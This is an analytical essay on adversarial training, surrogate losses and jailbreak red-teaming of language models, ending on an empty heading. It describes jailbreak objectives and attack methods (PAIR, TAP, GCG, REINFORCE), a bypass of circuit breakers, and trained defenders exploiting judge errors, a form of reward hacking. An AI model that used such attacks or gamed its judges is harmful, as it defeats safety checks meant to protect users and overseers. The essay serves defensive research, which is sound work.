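An image has no adversarial examples if the highest loss that any permitted change can cause is below 1 bit, so a defender that pushes the worst-case loss this low has a real guarantee. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that training on attacks that maximise a stand-in loss does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. However, the guarantee does not cover images whose worst-case loss stays above 1 bit, which made up more than half the test images in their experiments. The guarantee also requires the attacker to find the true maximum of the loss, which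 training only approximates.

### Separate scores for attacker and defender

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the attacker a different score, the negative margin. For a wrong label j, this is the classifier's score for j minus its score for the right label y:

Mⱼ = fⱼ − f_y.

The attacker looks for the permitted change and wrong label that maximise Mⱼ. In the thousand-label example, with the probabilities as scores, the largest margin is −0.0001 for change A and 0.0002 for change B, so the attacker now picks B.

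According to their Proposition 1, this always works if the attacker finds the true maximum. If the maximum is positive, some wrong label scores higher than the right one, so the attacker has an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no wrong label scores higher anywhere within the limit, so no adversarial example exists (counting ties as correct). The attacker can search by following the gradient of the margin for each wrong label, so it doesn't need an approximate objective.

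Robey and colleagues' general principle is that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error. A difference between two probabilities is such a bound, because it never exceeds 1 and is never positive when the predicted label is right. A difference between raw scores can exceed 1, but the proposition depends only on its sign. Being a lower bound is not enough, because a score of −1 for every attack is also a lower bound but would not help the attacker choose between attacks. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, build a different lower bound by reflecting the surrogate loss about the origin, and prove that an attack on a two-layer network converges when it maximises this bound.

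The defender still minimises cross-entropy, which makes the game general-sum. Moving from change A to change B raises the attacker's score and lowers the defender's loss, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. Here, giving the players different scores brings both closer to the error they are actually competing over.

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each image, it searches once per wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin, so it needs nine searches with ten labels and 999 with a thousand. In BETA training, the defender updates its weights on the attacks found, treating each attack as fixed and ignoring how it would shift as the weights change.

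### Results on small images

Robey and colleagues compared BETA training with four established methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with ten labels. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. FGSM training uses an attack that takes a single step up the slope of the loss, while the attack in PGD training takes several smaller steps. TRADES and MART are later methods that also use a multi-step attack, here with ten steps.

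The table gives the percentage of test images that each model labelled correctly under ten-step PGD and under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Best" is the copy of the model that did best on a separate validation set during training, and "last" is the copy from the end of training.

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.64 | 1.49 | 41.56 | 0.00 |
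| PGD | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 49.08 | 41.12 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The last FGSM-trained model withstood only the attack it was trained against. It labelled 94.22% of images correctly under FGSM, compared with 75.43% of unaltered images, so the attack no longer reduced its accuracy, but it labelled none correctly under APGD. This is poor evidence against cross-entropy, because ten-step PGD maximises the same kind of loss as FGSM and cut the model's accuracy to 1.49%. The main fault was FGSM's weak search.

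The other three established methods show robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 46.74% to 39.90% with PGD training, but only from 45.67% to 45.39% with ten-step BETA training. Robey and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's score. They may be right, but BETA also searches nine times per image, while standard PGD training searches once, and they did not give the established methods the same amount of search. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the PGD-trained model lost only 1.74 points under APGD. Its final checkpoint was more accurate under APGD than under PGD, which is odd if APGD is the stronger attack.

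When each method's best copy is compared, BETA training does about as well as the others. Under APGD, the ten-step version scored 44.32%, against 44.36% for PGD training and 45.00% for MART. The twenty-step version reached 45.27%, but with twice as many steps per search. The advantage of BETA training is that its last copy is about as good as its best. However, developers can already avoid most of the damage from robust overfitting by keeping the best copy, and BETA training takes considerably longer to run.

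The evidence for BETA is stronger when it is used as a test. Ten-step PGD left the best PGD-trained model with 46.74% accuracy, and forty-step PGD lowered this only to 45.91%. Ten-step BETA lowered accuracy to 43.64%. BETA took about ninety steps in total, so part of its advantage may come from extra search, but extra steps had helped PGD little.

Robey and colleagues also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust models on a public leaderboard. BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. One of AutoAttack's components, which also targets particular wrong labels, matched or very slightly outperformed BETA on all nine models when run for the same number of steps. Practitioners had therefore already found attacks that avoid the problem, and Robey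 and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why these attacks work.

Even a good attack can prove only that failures exist. Proposition 1 assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but a search through a neural network may not find it. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) makes the same point about AutoAttack, which gives a lower bound on the error under attack that may be far below the true error. Proving that no attack succeeds requires certified methods, which compute an upper bound.

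### Which losses a defender can trust

The defender's use of cross-entropy is also a problem. An upper bound guarantees a low error only if the defender can make the bound low, which is often impossible under attack. The defender then needs to know whether minimising the surrogate loss also minimises the error. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every distribution of data, the error approaches its minimum whenever a sequence of classifiers brings the average surrogate loss towards its minimum.

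Most of the theory covers classifiers that output a single number and use its sign to choose between two labels, +1 and −1. The usual convex losses, including cross-entropy, are consistent when there is no attacker but not when there is one. (A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.)

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a simple counterexample, adapted from earlier work, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Suppose both labels are equally likely everywhere, and all the inputs lie so close together that the attacker can move any one to the position of any other. The lowest possible error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. Consider a classifier that outputs 0.01 at one central point and −0.01 everywhere else. Whatever the right label is, the attacker can move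 the input to where the output has the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is about 1.007 bits, barely above the minimum of 1. Shrinking the outputs towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

A stand-in loss is calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises the error it stands in for. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. When the label is uncertain, convex losses favour outputs near zero, which an attacker can flip. In one of their simulations, 10.4% of inputs were close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable under a convex loss, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex one.

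Bao and colleagues also claimed that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version, though their result about convex losses still held. Awasthi and colleagues also concluded that no continuous loss is consistent under attack without assumptions about the data.

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) traced part of the confusion to how the papers treated an output of exactly zero. Some counted it as an error for both labels, which can make convex losses look inconsistent even without an attacker, because always outputting zero can minimise the loss while being counted as wrong every time. Meunier and colleagues counted zero as a prediction of +1 and still found that no convex loss is consistent under attack.

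Frank and Niles-Weed then found the exact condition for two labels, allowing the defender to use any classifier instead of a restricted family such as linear ones. Write φ(α) for the loss when the output favours the right label by α. The loss is consistent under attack if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α is below φ(0).

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss from outputting zero. The condition therefore requires some nonzero output to have a lower average loss than zero does on such an input. No convex loss meets this condition, but the ρ-margin loss does. It is 1 when α is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 at α = ρ. When the two labels are equally likely, an output of ρ has an average loss of ½, compared with 1 for an output of zero.

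Developers do not have to give up cross-entropy. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) argues that convex losses work if the defender chooses the decision threshold appropriately. In the counterexample, a threshold of 0.02 instead of zero would give every input the same label and bring the error back to 50%. Meunier and colleagues show that the usual losses remain consistent when some classifier can resist every permitted attack. Bao and colleagues found that convex losses can be calibrated when essentially no input has a nearly even chance of either label.

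The counterexample is also unusual. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data spread smoothly over the input space, losses that don't meet the condition fail only if the best classifier under attack is not essentially unique. In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are equally good, while mixtures of the two can be much worse. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls such cases rather atypical and proves bounds on how fast the error falls as the surrogate loss falls. Some of these bounds apply to convex losses, though they depend on the data.

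These results also limit BETA's guarantees. With two labels, an attacker chooses the same changes whether it maximises the margin or cross-entropy, so BETA training reduces to ordinary adversarial training and the counterexample applies to it too. Changing the attacker's score ensures that a perfect search finds any existing failure, but it does not ensure that the defender then learns the best defence. Robey and colleagues leave a consistency analysis of BETA to future work.

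### Rewarding an agreeable opening

Many automated searches for language model jailbreaks use a stand-in with a similar flaw. They maximise the probability that the model's reply will begin with a fixed agreeable phrase, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to help. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that such models often don't. In one case, the search made Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, more than 60% likely to begin with the chosen phrase, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

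The probability of an agreeable opening is neither an upper nor a lower bound on harm. A reply can open agreeably and contain nothing dangerous, as Gemma's did. It can also open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, which Geisler and colleagues saw in some of their successful attacks. An attacker that maximises this probability may therefore settle on harmless replies and miss harmful ones.

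Geisler and colleagues kept the existing search methods and changed the objective. Their attacker samples replies that the target would actually give and maximises a judge's estimate of how harmful they are. They tested both objectives on 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. With one search method, the new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% against Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% against Llama 2 7B. With a second method, the gains were smaller, from 57% to 69% against Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 22% against Llama 2 7B.

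Better search does not seem to explain the gains. In a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, a cruder search that picked candidates by harm did much better than the standard search that picked them by the opening phrase. Judge error is a more serious worry. With the first search method, the same judge supplied both the attacker's reward and the final verdict, so the attacker could have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. The second method used a different judge for the reward, and success still rose for all five models tested, which suggests much of the improvement is real. The gap between J and H remains, since both judges may make the same mistakes.

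Maximising a stand-in loss can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to break off harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests when it searched for an agreeable opening and on 23% when it searched for harmful replies. The paper's abstract highlights a success rate of 50%, but this comes from a test that was easier for the attacker. That test covered only requests on which the attack had already beaten the unprotected model, and the attacker started from the harmful replies it had obtained there.

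## Training an attacker and a defender together

In image classification, the attacker is usually a fixed search procedure that starts over on each image. An attacker built from a language model can learn, so developers can train it alongside the defender and let each adapt to the other's latest behaviour.

Three recent systems train an attacker and a defender together, each with a mathematical argument about where the training should lead. Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, which gives the attacker and defender opposite rewards for the outcome of each round. Wen and colleagues built MAGIC, which is designed to reach a stricter kind of equilibrium. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) built AdvGame, described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and deliberately dropped opposite rewards.

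### The rewards in Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, one language model acts as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Half the seed prompts are harmful requests and half are benign requests that resemble them. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to hide its intent, or a benign seed to make it look suspicious. Half the seeds skip this step and go to the defender unchanged. The defender receives only the resulting prompt, and neither side has access to the other's private reasoning.

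A judge then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The main judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. The defender gains u for a harmless reply and loses u for a harmful one. It also gains v for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses v for doing the opposite.

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
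|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | u + v |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | u − v |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −u − v |
| Benign | Harmless answer | u + v |
| Benign | Refusal | u − v |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Training includes benign prompts because a defender trained only on harmful ones could get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

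Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Each player gets one for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker gets the other when the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or benign, as the seed prompt, which keeps the mix of prompts balanced.

### The safety theorem

In Theorem 1, Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified game with a single reward, r, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. An unsafe reply earns −1 and a safe reply earns between 0 and 1. They assume that a flat refusal is always safe, though of low quality, so it never earns less than 0. They conclude that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt earns at least 0, which means the judge rates it safe.

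The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to a prompt x.

1. The attacker could send x every time, which would hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward.
2. The attacker is already playing a best response, so the defender must be earning −1 at this equilibrium.
3. The defender could refuse every prompt instead and earn at least 0.
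4. The defender is therefore not playing a best response, so this is not an equilibrium.

Only step 2 depends on the attacker's objective. It works because an unsafe reply to any prompt gives the attacker the maximum reward, so an attacker getting less would switch to that prompt. The other steps use only the defender's reward.

### A counterexample with two prompts

The museum's guide shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose there are only two messages a visitor can send. Message 1 asks for the password outright, and message 2 asks for a riddle whose answer is the password. The guide loses 1 for a leak in reply to either message. The developer rewards the attacker only for leaks in reply to message 1, perhaps because nobody thought of riddles when designing the score. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff and then the guide's.

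| | Guide refuses | Guide leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Message 2 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends message 1, and the guide refuses message 1 but would leak the password in reply to message 2. The attacker earns 0 and would still earn 0 if it switched messages. The guide also earns 0, its maximum, because message 2 never arrives and so the leak never lowers its reward. Neither player can earn more by changing its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the guide is unsafe on message 2.

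If the developer also rewarded leaks in reply to message 2, the attacker would switch to that message. The guide would then lose 1 in every round until it learned to refuse.

The game also has safer equilibria, including one where the guide refuses both messages. An attacker that is indifferent between the messages might sometimes try message 2, which would teach the guide to refuse it. But a small penalty on message 2, perhaps for its length, would give the attacker a reason never to send it.

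The proof still holds when the two objectives are not exactly opposed, as long as every unsafe reply gives the attacker a higher score than any safe reply. If x draws an unsafe reply, the attacker can score more than it would from any safe reply. At equilibrium it must therefore send at least one prompt that draws an unsafe reply, but the defender would gain by refusing that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. S can thus underrate some harms relative to others without breaking the theorem, provided it still ranks every harm above every harmless outcome. The museum's score does not meet this condition because it gives the attacker no more for a leak through a riddle than for a refusal.

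### Treating extra rewards as constraints

Self-RedTeam is not exactly zero-sum because of its format and faithfulness rewards. Such additions are common. For example, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both sides on several reward channels at once.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues respond by treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies each player may use. Both players must follow the format. The attacker must also remain able to produce benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse benign queries. Within these rules, the players compete over r alone, so the game is zero-sum again. Training can't enforce the rules exactly, so it penalises violations with weight λ. As λ grows without limit, the penalised game approaches the constrained one, and for large finite values its solution stays close to that of the constrained game.

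This restores the theorem's guarantee, but only against attackers that obey the rules. A rule against message 2 would turn the museum's game into a zero-sum contest over message 1. The guide could still give the password to anyone who asked for a riddle, and real visitors would not have to follow the rule.

Liu and colleagues write that the guarantee applies "verbatim", but the proof relies on the defender falling back on refusing everything, which the rules forbid. It also relies on the attacker sending the same prompt every time, which may conflict with the requirement to produce benign prompts.

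A small change to the argument closes both gaps. The defender can fall back on refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones harmlessly, and the attacker can send x only for seeds where the rules allow it. The argument then covers every prompt that the rules allow for at least one seed, provided such a defender exists.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. They report that nearly 100% of the defender's replies during training were harmless, which they take as a sign that training gets close. That rate covers only the attacks the defender trained on. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied the seeds, Qwen2.5-14B (an open model from Alibaba) still gave harmful replies 37.2% of the time after training, down from 74.2%.

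Training the two sides together did help, because the same model gave harmful replies to 50.5% of these prompts when it trained on a fixed set of attacks. Joint training also made the attacker repeat itself less. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic appeared in more than 30% of attacks in Self-RedTeam.

### Requiring a safe reply to every prompt

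Theorem 1 assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Wen and colleagues point out that for such chatbots, the theorem guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0.

This matters even when the objectives are exactly opposed. Suppose the guide's best reply to message 1 is a refusal worth 0, while message 2 has a helpful and harmless reply worth 1. The attacker always sends message 1, and the guide always refuses it. If the attacker sent message 2, the guide would give the helpful reply half the time and leak the password the other half, for an average of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, even though anyone who sends message 2 has an even chance of getting the password.

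MAGIC excludes such cases by aiming for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. By Theorem 3.2 of Wen and colleagues, if every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, then every reply the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe.

The proof takes one prompt at a time. The safe reply earns at least 0, so the best available reward is also at least 0. Giving any probability to a reply that earns less than the best would lower the defender's average reward. An optimal defender therefore gives only replies that earn the best reward, so all its replies earn at least 0.

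The proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so the theorem holds for any attacker objective. This is useful because MAGIC's attacker also earns a format reward, which makes the game slightly general-sum. But the result's strength comes from the definition of equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best reply to every prompt. If every prompt has a safe reply, this is nearly the same as requiring safety on every prompt. Training a defender to meet that requirement is the hard part.

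MAGIC trains the players in turns. It first freezes the attacker, which writes one prompt for each seed. The defender tries a group of replies to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours the replies that score above the group's average. MAGIC then freezes the defender and trains the attacker in the same way. Because the defender gets feedback only on prompts that the attacker proposes, the attacker's objective shapes the defender's training data, even though that objective does not appear in the theorem. If the museum's attacker never proposes message 2, the guide will learn to refuse it only if its training on message 1 happens to carry over.

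Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the attacker's learning contributed. The table shows the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded and the share of suspicious-looking benign prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender alone, on plain prompts | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Defender against a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
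| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

On this test, letting the attacker learn made the defender more willing to answer benign prompts but also easier to attack. The full system kept more of the model's general usefulness, with a win rate of 33.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 23.5% with the frozen attacker.

The trained model also remained vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. Wen and colleagues tested it with X-Teaming, which generates such attacks, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked for a given request. MAGIC lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

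### What the theorems assume about the judge

Both theorems define safety by the judge's score, so neither protects against the judge's errors. If the museum's judge only searches for the word "heron", a guide can count as safe under both theorems while giving every child a riddle that reveals the password.

The theorems' definition of safety matches the judge's harm label only when the developer sets u higher than v. In both systems, refusing a benign prompt earns the defender u − v, and answering it harmfully earns v − u. If v is larger than u and the defender has no harmless answer to give, its best reply is the harmful one.

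Both theorems also assume that a safe refusal is always available. This is plausible for a chatbot, although a judge could flag a refusal that repeats dangerous details from the request. It is less plausible for an agent, since stopping halfway through moving someone's files could cause damage. Even when stopping is harmless, a defender that stops whenever it sees something suspicious would lose the reward that Wallace and colleagues give for finishing the task.

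### The gibberish problem

Paulus and colleagues argue that opposite rewards make the attacker's task too easy. In AdvGame, as in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites harmful and benign seeds. The defender's reward favours complying when the seed is benign and deflecting when it is harmful. To deflect well, the defender engages with the question but steers towards safe, related information.

If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues expect such training to end far from equilibrium, with a defender that is not robust.

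The developer wants the attacker to find prompts that draw dangerous help or needless refusals. When the defender's reward also covers the quality of its replies, making the attacker's and defender's objectives exactly opposed causes the attacker's reward to diverge from this goal, because the attacker is also rewarded for lowering that quality.

The size of the problem depends on the judge. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) disagrees with Paulus and colleagues, arguing that zero-sum rewards stabilise training by preventing degenerate solutions in which both players' scores rise together. Its judge rates replies from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for fully carrying out a prohibited request. Gibberish would presumably get a low rating, so the attacker would have little reason to try to elicit it.

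Self-RedTeam is somewhere in between. WildGuard would probably label a gibberish response as harmless and not a refusal. On a harmful prompt, this would lower the defender's reward from u + v to u − v, which gives the attacker some incentive to make the defender produce gibberish. On a benign prompt, the defender would still earn u + v.

AdvGame's solution is to reward the attacker for specific mistakes.

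| Seed | Reply that earns the defender a reward | Reply that earns the attacker a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Deflection |

(One equation in the December 2025 version of the paper prints the defender's two labels the wrong way round. The table follows the text and the paper's other definition.)

Neither player gets a reward when the attacker writes gibberish, which makes the game general-sum. To succeed, the attacker has to make a harmful request look benign, or a benign one look harmful.

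This reward creates its own loophole, because the defender isn't given the seed and the judge that compares replies isn't given the rewritten prompt. Suppose the seed is a benign question about what herons eat, and the attacker asks about the museum's opening hours instead. The guide answers helpfully, but the judge compares that answer with the question about herons and treats it as a deflection. AdvGame therefore separately checks whether the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's meaning. An unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one, and the defender isn't trained on its replies to unfaithful prompts.

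In the main version of AdvGame, the judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring them, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. When Paulus and colleagues tried a judge that scored replies one at a time, training rewards looked higher but the defender became both less safe and less useful. They suspect that the models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

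Pairwise comparison doesn't ensure that the judge's standard matches the harm criterion. Under the instructions Paulus and colleagues published for judging replies to harmful requests, a plain refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10, while an informative reply that leaks "minor operational details" scores 6 or 7. A defender that learns this scale will prefer leaking minor details to refusing.

### An ideal defender that ignores the attacker

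Paulus and colleagues also show that AdvGame has a unique Nash equilibrium. Each player's objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting model. For each seed and rewritten prompt, the defender's best policy therefore has the same exp(r/β) form as an attacker's under such a penalty, where r is now the defender's reward for a reply. The argument assumes that the defender can set its replies to each prompt independently, as in a lookup table. The attacker then chooses its best policy against this ideal defender.

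The defender's best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so an ideal defender would be the same whether the attacker sought harmful compliance, gibberish or something else. The attacker's objective matters because real training falls short of this ideal. It determines which prompts the defender trains on, and it also influences how the defender responds to other prompts, because the same weights produce all its replies.

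The drift penalty also removes the bad equilibrium in the two-message example. It keeps the attacker from giving zero probability to any prompt that its starting model might send, so the guide would occasionally receive message 2 and have to handle it well.

In practice, "occasionally" may mean never. AdvGame sets β to 0.1, so if two prompts are equally likely under the attacker's starting model and one earns one unit less reward, the attacker will send that one exp(10), or about 22,000, times less often. A training run could easily end before sampling it.

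The same penalty weakens the guarantee for the defender. Every reply the starting model might have given keeps some probability, so training can make a leak very rare but not impossible. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also penalise drift, so neither trains on exactly the game its theorem describes.

The defender's independence from the attacker also requires the defender to know the original seed. The ideal defender does, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, but the trained one sees only the rewritten prompt and has to guess. Suppose the attacker turns two seeds, a request for the password and an innocent question about wildlife, into the same message, "Which birds live by the pond?" The guide should probably answer if nine in ten of these messages come from the innocent seed, and deflect if nine in ten come from the other. The best reply therefore depends on how often the attacker sends the message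 for each seed. The faithfulness check reduces such overlaps but can't eliminate them, because the same question can serve either purpose.

### Comparing the results

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The main version of AdvGame, AdvGame-DPO-MD, learns from pairwise preferences and generates its training data with a moving average of recent weights. AdvGame-GRPO uses reinforcement learning on individual scores, so it is the version closest to Self-RedTeam. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates, so lower is better.

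| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame-DPO-MD | AdvGame-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, stored adversarial prompts | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 32.9% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |

PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine readable prompts against the target. GCG uses the target's internals to search for strings of characters, which are often unreadable. AdvGame-DPO-MD resisted the readable attacks much better than Self-RedTeam but did slightly worse against GCG. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, and Paulus and colleagues chose not to train against unreadable attacks. Training still gave some protection against GCG, whose success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

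The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attacker's reward. AdvGame trains separate models for the two roles, while Self-RedTeam uses one model for both. AdvGame's judge for Qwen has 32 billion parameters, compared with WildGuard's 7 billion. AdvGame also had far more computation, with up to 48 hours on sixteen processors compared with two to four hours on four processors of the same type. Paulus and colleagues tested many of AdvGame's components separately, but the December 2025 version of their paper includes no run with zero-sum rewards.

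The GRPO version, which keeps the changed reward and the separate models but drops the pairwise preferences, provides a partial check. Its success rate on the stored HarmBench prompts is 14.9%, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, so most of the main version's lead on that test probably comes from how it learns, and little from what the attacker is rewarded for. The GRPO version still has a large lead against PAIR and TAP, but that lead could come from the changed reward, the separate models, the larger judge or the extra computation.

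AdvGame was less successful at avoiding needless refusals on Llama 3.1 8B. AdvGame-DPO-MD reduced the success rate of the stored HarmBench prompts from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the model also answered fewer benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8% to 69.9%. The attacker was rewarded for causing deflection on benign seeds, which should have exposed this weakness during training, yet the defender did not learn to overcome it. On XSTest, a different set of benign prompts, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so the problem may be specific to the more deceptively worded prompts in WildJailbreak.

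The measurements also vary between research groups. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam and found that it answered 72.8% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues, who used a different judge, report 93.6% for theirs.

MAGIC also outperformed Self-RedTeam in tests by Wen and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The PAIR attack succeeded on 25.3% of requests against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, while GCG succeeded on 11.3% against MAGIC and 22.5% against Self-RedTeam. These figures cannot be used to rank MAGIC against AdvGame because the two groups got different results even on the unmodified model. GCG's success rate against that model was 43.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests and 61.6% in those by Paulus and colleagues.

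## Committing to a defence when the attacker wants something else

In AdvGame, the ideal defender could choose its reply to each prompt separately, so its best policy did not depend on what the attacker wanted. Real developers have limited time and computation, and their users will tolerate only so many needless refusals, so better protection against one kind of attack often means weaker protection against another. To decide where to put their effort, developers have to predict which attacks will come, and that depends on what the attacker wants.

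Airport police and coastguards face the same problem when they deploy guards and patrol boats. Game theorists model it as a security game, and the Los Angeles airport police, the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard have all used such models to plan patrols.

### Security games

In a security game, the attacker picks one of several targets, and the defender has too few guards to protect them all. The defender chooses at random among the possible assignments of guards. This gives each target i a coverage cᵢ, the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes. If there are K guards and each can protect any one target, the coverages add up to at most K.

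Each player has two payoffs for every target, one for an attack on it when it is covered and one for an attack when it is not. A player's expected payoff from an attack on target i is

cᵢ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × (payoff if uncovered).

The model's only assumption about how the two sides' payoffs relate is that more coverage on the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Otherwise, the two sides can value the targets quite differently. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of an attack, which may matter little to the defender. Security games are therefore general-sum, and both sides can even gain from the same change, such as when an attacker switches from a sensitive, well-guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender hardly values.

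### Coverage follows the attacker's values

Suppose first that the attacker cannot observe the coverage, so the players in effect move simultaneously. By Theorem 3.4 of Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are then exactly the minimax strategies, which minimise the highest expected payoff that any target offers the attacker. These strategies do not depend on the defender's own payoffs.

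One half of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender uses coverage c at an equilibrium, but another coverage c′ would lower the attacker's best payoff. The attacker attacks only the targets with the highest payoff to it under c. All of these would be worth less to it under c′, so c′ must cover each of them more heavily. The defender would then gain by switching to c′, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. For the other half, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. They show that this changes how often the attacker hits each target at equilibrium but leaves the defender's equilibrium strategies the same.

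A maximin strategy maximises the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses the target that is worst for the defender. Minimax and maximin strategies are the same in a zero-sum game but can differ in a security game. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one guard. The attacker gets 1 from any uncovered target and 0 from a covered one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for missing the attacker.

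| Strategy | Coverage | Defender's payoff if the attack is on target 1, 2 or 3 | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 2/3 |
| Maximin | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11, 6/11, 6/11 | 9/11 |

The minimax strategy makes the targets equally attractive to the attacker, while the maximin strategy makes them equally good for the defender.

If the attacker can study the coverage before choosing a target, the defender is a Stackelberg leader. By Theorem 3.8, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a minimax strategy, and so a Nash strategy, as long as a guard who can cover a set of targets (a schedule) can also cover any subset of it. Checkpoints at the Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each covers one target, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly both flights of a return trip.

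When the condition holds, the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching, because the Stackelberg strategy is an equilibrium strategy in both cases. Whether the attacker has been watching still affects which target it hits. In the example above, minimax coverage leaves the attacker indifferent among the three targets. A defender who commits publicly can lower the coverage of target 3 very slightly, which draws the attack there and gives the defender a payoff of almost 1.

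### Three kinds of attack on the museum's guide

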